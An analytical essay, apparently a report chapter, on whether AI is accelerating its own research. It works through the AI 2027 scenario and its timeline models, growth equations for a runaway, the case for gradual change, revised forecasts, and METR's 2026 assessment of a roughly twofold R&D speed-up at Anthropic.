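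Other causes probably contributed. AI companies were putting more computing power into famous problems than before, to show what their models could do. The work was also cheap. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of new results on ten problems, which took roughly $2,000 of computation in total at the prices of an existing model. Once a model is good enough, a company can try it in a few days on a whole list of problems that might each take a mathematician years.

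Some earlier figures suggested a wave of mathematical discoveries, but none measured its size. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Its organisers reclassified 111 of them from open to solved during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, between five and six a month, but some of these were older solutions that had only just come to light. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) used standard lists of open problems, such as Hilbert's and the Millennium problems, as a crude measure of progress. It concluded that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to quantify.

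Djbinder's data do not support the idea that AI had merely found one easy trick, disproving conjectures by searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count is a limited measure of mathematics as a whole, because how often papers mention a problem measures its fame, and solving a famous problem may or may not lead to much else.

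The wave was sudden, but it was not a runaway. It would have looked much the same if people had made all the improvements to the models, because a proof in number theory does not help to build the next model. AI research could also begin to accelerate without any famous result.

### What the height of a line can tell us

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite this gap between scores and outcomes to argue against using graphs to predict when superintelligence will arrive. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But they argue that the graph does not show what will happen when the line reaches a certain height, which is usually what people want to know.

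Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. Perplexity falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, and developers can predict a model's perplexity before they build it. But nobody could have worked out in advance how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess. Developers had to build the models and have them play. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, nobody knows which point on any graph corresponds to an AI that could kill everyone.

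One reply is that METR chose its scale to avoid this problem. Most people can picture a task that takes an engineer a whole day, but a perplexity of 10 means nothing to them. Anyone who extended the four-month doubling trend in March 2025 would have expected that by April 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take an engineer about ten hours, with a 50% success rate. That forecast was closer to the truth than most experts' expectations, and it was useful to employers and governments even if it did not show when AI would become dangerous.

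The reply works for tasks like those METR used, but it is much weaker for other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual jobs from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index. METR's November tests had a similar result for work that requires judgement. Models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

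Forecasters can narrow the gap between benchmark scores and real outcomes by recording what models at each level do and extrapolating from those records. OpenAI's figures on research tasks, for example, measure the outcome directly, so they need no conversion from a benchmark score. This works best for outcomes that change gradually. If AI completes 23% of a certain kind of task in March and 46% in October, a higher figure the following spring is a reasonable guess.

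Extrapolation works badly for anything that has never happened. Before 2026, almost no problems near the top of djbinder's list had been solved, so there was little to extrapolate from, and there is no record of AI research continuing without people. A trend line can show when models will probably complete month-long programming tasks, but not whether they could then run a research programme.

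## The AI 2027 scenario and its critics

There is no record of AI research running without people, so anyone estimating when a runaway would happen has to model that stage. The most detailed attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account of how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is one of the most successful competitive forecasters. Scott Alexander, who reviewed Cotra's forecast, turned their material into a story.

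Kokotajlo, Lifland and their coauthors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for a runaway, but they did not think one probable by then. Lifland's median for the first big milestone was 2030. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They knew that so much detail made the exact story unlikely, but thought it worth working through specific possibilities.

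### From coding agents to superintelligence

OpenBrain trains its models above all to help with AI research. Each model speeds up work on the next.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast programmer that needs close management | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 times |
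| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies doing most of the research | 10 times |
| August 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, with 300,000 copies at work | 50 times |

A speed of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The figure covers only progress in algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues consider about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so at a speed of 10, overall progress is only about five times as fast.

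The speeds are also relative to what people would have achieved, so a high speed need not last long. If human researchers would reach the limits of current methods in five to ten years, AI researchers working 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days and then stall.

In the scenario, a training loop like AlphaGo Zero's makes Agent-3 possible. OpenBrain lets a model think for longer, runs many copies and keeps the best results, then trains a new model to produce such results directly. Earlier loops worked only where a program could check the answers. By March 2027 in the story, models can also evaluate work that has no clear right answer, so OpenBrain can use the loop for almost any task. The assumption that models can do this is at least as important as the dates, because without it the loop would improve programming and mathematics but not the choice of experiments.

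The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down. Both start from roughly the same premises and the same rapid progress.

### The models behind the dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues used one model to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive and another to forecast what would happen after that. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task at an AI company as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The first model extrapolates METR's time horizons, then adds time to account for the differences between METR's tasks and real work.

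In early 2025, the horizon at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes. In the scenario, it reaches years of human work by March 2027. Getting from 15 minutes to even one working year, or 2,000 hours, takes 13 doublings. At four months each, they would take until the middle of 2029. But in one version of the model, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The thirteenth then ends in August 2027, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

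The early date therefore depended on doublings getting faster, which the 2025 data did little to support. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal objected that such a curve would reach infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI systems were at the time. In July, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their median forecast a year and a half later.

The problem remained in the AI Futures Model, which replaced this one in December 2025. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the newer model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one that controls whether doublings get easier could move its forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters, which makes its assumptions easier to find but doesn't make its forecast right. It put near-complete automation of AI research in about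 2032.

The takeoff model covers the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long human researchers would need if they worked only on software, then divided by the speed-up from AI. In the story, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher takes five months, while the speed-up rises from 4 times to 25 times. If it rises smoothly and passes 10 times in June, those five months contain about four and a half years of ordinary research. The model therefore depends on estimates of the size of the remaining gap and how much AI would help close it, neither of which anybody could check in 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

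### The research equation

The growth model that Ord adapted to examine Good's missing premise also underlies most models of this stage. As before, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and β for ideas getting harder to find. If A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, R is the amount of research effort and δ sets the pace, the percentage growth rate of A, written g, is

g = δR^λA^(−β)

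Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Doubling efficiency divides it by 2^β, because the easy improvements are gone.

When people do all the research, their effort must grow by β/λ% for every 1% gain in efficiency to keep g constant. AI companies have been in roughly this position for most of the past decade, adding staff and chips each year.

If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, Z, then R = AZ, and the equation becomes

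g = δZ^λA^(λ−β)

Growth again accelerates if λ is greater than β. Buying more chips raises g but doesn't change this condition.

We can estimate λ/β from the period when people did the research. If growth was steady, the extra effort just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year and that efficiency at fixed tasks grew about 2.5-fold. Dividing the logarithms gives 1.07, barely above the threshold.

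Many writers call this ratio r, also the usual letter for the exponent in Good's growth equation. The exponent equals 1 + λ − β. Both quantities equal 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ a lot. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 but the exponent is only 1.3. A reader who mistook the ratio for the exponent would expect a much faster intelligence explosion than the estimate implies.

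Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and Epoch AI have published most of the estimates. The first two rows below come from Forethought and the next three from researchers connected with Epoch AI, all as collected by Tadepalli. The last column is calculated from the central estimate and shows how the time to double efficiency would change from one doubling to the next if AI did all the research, chips stayed fixed and λ were 1.

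| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range | Each new doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | Not given | 1 to 4 | Between the same time and 41% less |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 11% less time |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% more time |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% less time |
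| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% less time |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly science questions | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% less time |

Most of the central values are above 1, which is higher than we would expect from Thorstad's general argument about diminishing returns. But most of the ranges include values both above and below 1, so progress could either run away or fizzle out. Even some of the values above 1 imply a slow start. At 1.07, if the first doubling took a year, the tenth would still take about eight months. Only the estimate for language models suggests something like the scenario's pace, and it covers a short period when companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time.

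### Why efficiency may not be enough

The equation treats researchers as interchangeable amounts of work, so enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out the absurd consequence that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Running a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher may not produce any good ideas.

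In his model, AI progress therefore has two parts. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power does on tasks that AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Because tasks complement each other, improving efficiency alone soon leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks. A runaway needs both to improve quickly enough, because the slower one limits overall progress.

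Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated how capability grows from time horizons. He assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimated how working time is spread over short and long tasks from the 96 tasks in METR's test that people had completed while being timed. With that distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If 10% of research needed people before a doubling, about 4% would afterwards.

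After removing the growth that came from more computing power, he got a return of 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency was 1.07, so efficiency is much more likely to be the limit. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of a runaway, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

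The capability result is less secure than it looks. METR chose its tasks for testing AI, and there is no reason to expect AI researchers' working time to follow the same distribution. Tasks may also be hard for reasons other than length. For example, deciding which research programme to pursue can take an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If so, the last few per cent of research will take much longer to automate than the model implies.

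### Experiments need chips

All of these calculations treat research as labour, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. A new training method that seems promising in theory may fail in practice, and the only way to find out is to train a model with it. If there were a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, they would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

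Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same chips, if both inputs started out equally important.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100-fold | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

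The pace has a ceiling when σ is below 1, but not when σ is 1 or more. With the ceiling in the first column, even an unlimited supply of researchers only doubles the pace.

Kokotajlo and colleagues allowed for this bottleneck. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI coders do the work of 1.5 million of the best human programmers, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as normal. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers. OpenBrain has about 3,000 staff, so this is at least a 5,000-fold increase in labour, and it speeds up algorithmic progress 50-fold. This is close to the table's middle column, where a 5,000-fold increase in labour would speed up progress 71-fold. Under the left column's assumption, the speed-up would stall at twice the normal pace in the spring of 2027.

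The evidence for choosing a column is thin. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from the spending of leading AI companies, and two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. Labour could easily replace computing power in one version, but the two were almost perfect complements in the other, which allowed for the growing size of the models that researchers need to experiment on. The right version depends on whether a method that works on a small model usually works on a large one, which researchers often can't tell in advance.

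*AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips because they can choose more informative experiments, make fewer mistakes and stop hopeless runs early. About half of the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from using computing power better, so there is clearly room for such gains. But the stock of chips also grew over that period, and some of the better methods probably depended on larger experiments, so the record does not show how fast algorithms would improve alone.

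Alexander is undecided. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he writes that nobody knows what happens when there is far more research talent than computing power, and that self-improvement could stall for lack of chips or accelerate without any obvious limit. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so its 49% figure applies only if experiments don't become the bottleneck.

### The case for gradual change

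The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, made the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse at it, and before that, one that is mediocre. Because many companies compete to build useful systems, they will use each of these as soon as it is profitable. By the time the extremely good one arrives, he argued, its predecessors will already have sped up research and transformed the economy, so its arrival will look like one more step.

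Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring the fastest economic growth in history, and it would begin earlier than a sudden one because weaker systems would already have large effects.

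His argument is strong where progress comes from many small improvements and competitors quickly copy one another. It is weaker if some ability is nearly worthless until it is complete. People may still control the pace of research when an AI does 95% of a research job, but they no longer do once it does the whole job. Competition makes it likely that the 95% version will come first, though it doesn't guarantee a long interval before the full version.

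*AI 2027* agrees with Christiano on much of this. The speeds in the scenario rise from 1.5 to 50 through a series of intermediate systems, with no single breakthrough that turns ordinary AI into superintelligence. The scenario differs from his view mainly in timing, because OpenBrain makes the whole transition in under two years, when the outside world has hardly begun to adapt.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute much more of the scenario. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to have its sweeping effects. Factories gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption. They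 argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, and that faster invention does little to speed up the other two.

Part of their case concerns reliability. A self-driving car that handles 99% of situations makes an impressive demonstration but is useless as a taxi, and closing the gap took developers many years of driving on real roads. In work such as medicine, too, companies can learn how a system fails with patients only by using it with them, and they have to go slowly because mistakes are dangerous. Benchmark scores may rise quickly during this time, but nobody can tell from them when the product will be ready.

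Narayanan and Kapoor also question how much more intelligence alone can achieve. Machines play chess far better than people, but chess has fixed rules and no hidden information. They expect no such gap in tasks such as forecasting political events, where the outcome depends on chance and on facts nobody has. Much useful knowledge comes only from running slow trials or trying policies on real populations, and a more intelligent machine would also have to wait for the results.

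They note that the number of AI research papers doubles in less than two years but doubt that progress has kept up. Researchers have concentrated on one design, the transformer, for most of a decade despite its known weaknesses. A crowded field can neglect alternatives to its favourite approach, and automated researchers trained on the field's papers might make this worse.

### The reply from the scenario's side

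Alexander and the others replied that AI adoption is already much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Millions of people, including doctors, lawyers and government officials, began using chatbots at work without waiting for institutional approval. They also pointed to Epoch AI's finding that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every year. They argued that a field improving at this rate can hardly be stuck, whatever designs it uses, just as trains improved enormously while still running on wheels.

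They answered the claim about human limits by arguing that the best person in a large population is usually better than the best in a small one. If the greatest mathematicians were near the limit of what any mind could do, we would expect to see many people bunched just below them. We don't, so people's limits probably come from human biology. This argument is reasonable for mathematics and programming but much weaker for political forecasting, where even the best forecasters may be close to the limit of what the available information allows.

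The more important reply is that a runaway inside an AI company doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. The company uses its own AI and needs no licence to let it write training code. It can measure the results within days, and a failed experiment harms nobody. Most of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore absent inside the company. Their argument about reliability still applies, but with less force, because a research agent that fails half the time can be worth using if someone can easily discard the failures.

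Slow adoption is therefore better evidence about the consequences of a runaway than about its likelihood. Alexander expects much of this slowness himself. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing even half of knowledge jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Both sides could be right if AI research ran away inside a few companies while hospitals and courts changed little, at least for a time. This doesn't happen in the scenario because the superintelligence is also good at overcoming the barriers to adoption, which is one of the scenario's more speculative steps.

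### The score in December 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have graded their predictions several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put quantitative progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and found most of the descriptive predictions on schedule. By August, with more data, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%.

| Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
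|---|---|---|
| AI agents are unreliable but begin to change programming | 2025 | Right |
| Coding automation starts to speed up AI research | Early 2026 | Right, though the effect was at first smaller than predicted |
| China merges its AI projects and gives them most of its new chips | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| China's best models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Close, at about seven months |
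| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Wrong |
| The leading company earns $35 billion in the year | 2026 | Exceeded |
| AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress | End of 2026 | About right, with wide uncertainty |

The forecasters assigned most of these grades themselves, and in August they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the calculation. They still recorded clear misses. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns. The technical predictions did better than the political ones, as we might expect, because Kokotajlo and colleagues could extrapolate the technical ones from trends but had to invent the political ones.

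The last row depends on METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which is the next case. METR's best guess was that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the gain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI and places it five months ahead of the scenario. A simpler conversion gives a smaller lead. If algorithms account for half of progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up requires algorithmic progress to be 2.4 times as fast, which is between the scenario's figures for the end of 2026 and for January 2027.

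The uncertainty matters more than the choice of method. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. By the same simple conversion, the bottom of that range matches early 2026 in the scenario and the top matches March 2027, so real progress could be most of a year behind the scenario or several months ahead of it. The scenario did not predict a superhuman coder by December 2026, and none of the milestones that would distinguish a runaway from fast progress can be tested yet.

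Christiano's forecasts also have a mixed record. As he predicted, AI began to speed up research gradually, starting with mediocre systems. But he underestimated the pace of progress in at least one prominent case. In 2021 he gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a more abrupt takeoff, gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

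In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which reproduces three lectures from November, Christiano now argues that capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two as AI automates research. According to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down. Zvi comments that apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

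World output, however, is nowhere near doubling in four years. If a superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and the 2018 prediction would have failed. The prediction could still come true if the economy responded slowly, in which case Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about adoption.

Their position is the hardest to judge, because their forecast covers decades. The gap they described between benchmarks and useful work remains. In Epoch AI's trial of real jobs, even the models at the top of its index fell short of what Epoch expects from its employees. Their doubts about research progress seem to have held up less well. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it seems to be accelerating its own development, although the transformer remains the standard design.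 Neither development refutes their view of hospitals or factories, but both weaken the comparison with electricity, because electric motors never helped to design better motors at anything like this rate.

### Dates that moved both ways

The forecasters have repeatedly revised their dates. The milestones in the table differ. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. This is a slightly lower standard than the one for a superhuman coder. A superhuman AI researcher is the corresponding system for all AI research and is much harder to build.

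| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| Lifland's median, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| Kokotajlo's median, around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
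| All the forecasters, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The model's date for December 2025 comes from Isshiki (一色, 2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a column in the Japanese trade press that also gives July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki, who had thought the original scenario close to fortune-telling, welcomed the later dates as more realistic. Within months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the trend, moving Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians more than a year earlier.

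In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It doesn't require knowing which time horizon corresponds to a programmer's job. Kokotajlo estimated that these programmers worked at twice their normal speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

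This method's weak point is that the date depends heavily on the starting speed-up. Based on an experiment by METR, Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound for the speed-up in August 2026. From there, the extra speed must double almost nine times, which moves the date to the spring of 2030. Surveys at Anthropic had given a figure of 4, but programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

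METR's November assessment changed the forecasts more than any other evidence. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and the forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. So the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and half of these had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

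Selecting futures in this way is risky because when a measurement falls in the top 4% of a model's predictions, the model may be wrong or the measurement may be too high. Keeping only the matching runs assumes that the model is right and the world is one of its most explosive cases. Lifland and colleagues recognise the problem, and their forecast slowed when they also required a smaller speed-up in May. But most of their simpler methods rely on figures from the same company, so the agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

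In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He says anyone who had taken the companies' earlier reports seriously should have changed their forecast months before. His caution seems right. Forecasts for automated research went from the next decade to the next year in eleven months, mostly because of one uncertain estimate, and another such estimate could move them back.

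## The speed-up measured at Anthropic in 2026

The estimate behind those revised forecasts comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the gain. Researchers from outside the company went through its records to see whether AI was already speeding up AI research, which people in the earlier cases had argued about only as a future possibility.

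### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and data on how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reproduces METR's list of the material, which also includes headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

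The unreleased models mattered a great deal. The Indian Express describes three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated such models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them, so that it could place them on the same timeline as public ones.

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go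 faster. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement about how much of the gain came from AI.

METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. It adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities halfway through the process, and that METR acknowledged it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

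### A line twice as steep

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the slopes on METR's chart as about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 after it. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made as much benchmark progress in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

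METR's overall conclusion also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 times or near 3 times.

The confidence interval understates how much the index result depends on METR's choices, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

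| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| The same with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The assumptions about difficulty matter because Anthropic's best models now solve most of the tasks in its benchmarks. Their scores therefore depend on the few remaining tasks, and the points a model earns for solving one depend on how hard METR assumes it is. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. To explain the drop to 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

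A one-time jump can also be mistaken for a faster trend. Anthropic had placed Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a class of larger models, 5.8 points above the older trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, was only one point above it. The public models alone were therefore consistent with Anthropic having built one unusually good model and otherwise progressing as before. The newer internal models made this explanation less plausible, because their scores kept rising faster than the old trend.

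Part of the gain may still have been a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one, matched the points quite well. On this reading, the lasting speed-up is smaller than METR's headline figure.

METR adds two reasons why its estimate may be too high. The index consists mostly of tasks that a computer or a language model can mark, and progress on messier work may be slower. The years from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. The estimate could equally be too low, since gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

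### How much of the gain came from AI

Anthropic kept adding computing power, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The evidence for this, too, is mostly redacted.

METR is much less sure how much each of the remaining causes contributed. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. On the index, progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a gain of 0.9. If 80% of this gain comes from AI, AI contributed 0.72 and everything else 0.18. Without AI, the pace would then have been 1.18 times the old one, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). The table repeats the calculation for the other figures METR considers plausible.

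| Overall speed-up | Pace without AI | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The third row matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast. If AI produced only half of the 0.9 gain, its factor would fall from 1.6 to 1.3. The subtraction also treats the causes as separate, but they overlap somewhat, because a newly hired researcher gets more done with AI than without it.

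Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the causes. One, according to Brinsa, credited AI with making experiments quicker to set up. Programming an idea had once taken up to two days, so researchers left some ideas untested, and they now test far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

AI contributes mainly as an assistant. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly states that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. Lenat divided the work with EURISKO in a similar way, letting the program run the trials while he decided which results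 were worth pursuing.

### Why a doubled rate is not yet a runaway

Progress at a constant 29 points a year is a straight line on the index, as was progress at 15. If capability is the exponential of the index, both lines represent exponential growth in capability, at different rates. In the growth equation from Good's case, k has roughly doubled, while r could still be 1.

A runaway would require the speed-up itself to keep rising from one generation of models to the next. The table below shows how many points Anthropic's best model would gain if the pace started at 29 points a year and then halved, stayed the same or doubled each year.

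| Time elapsed | Pace halves yearly | Pace stays the same | Pace doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| 6 months | 12.3 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 year | 21 | 29 | 42 |
| 2 years | 31 | 58 | 126 |

The last column shows A log A growth, which eventually grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. After three months it is only about half a point ahead of the steady line. Pairs of Anthropic models with the same date differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points on METR's chart, so nobody could tell the columns apart that early, though the difference would be obvious after two years.

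There are some hints that the pace is still rising. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models. If the pace had changed only once, new data should have made the estimate more precise without repeatedly raising it. Dprkay suspects that the true figure was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. METR also warns that it may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen again. However, the three estimates are weak evidence of a trend, because they have wide margins and the first is only a lower bound.

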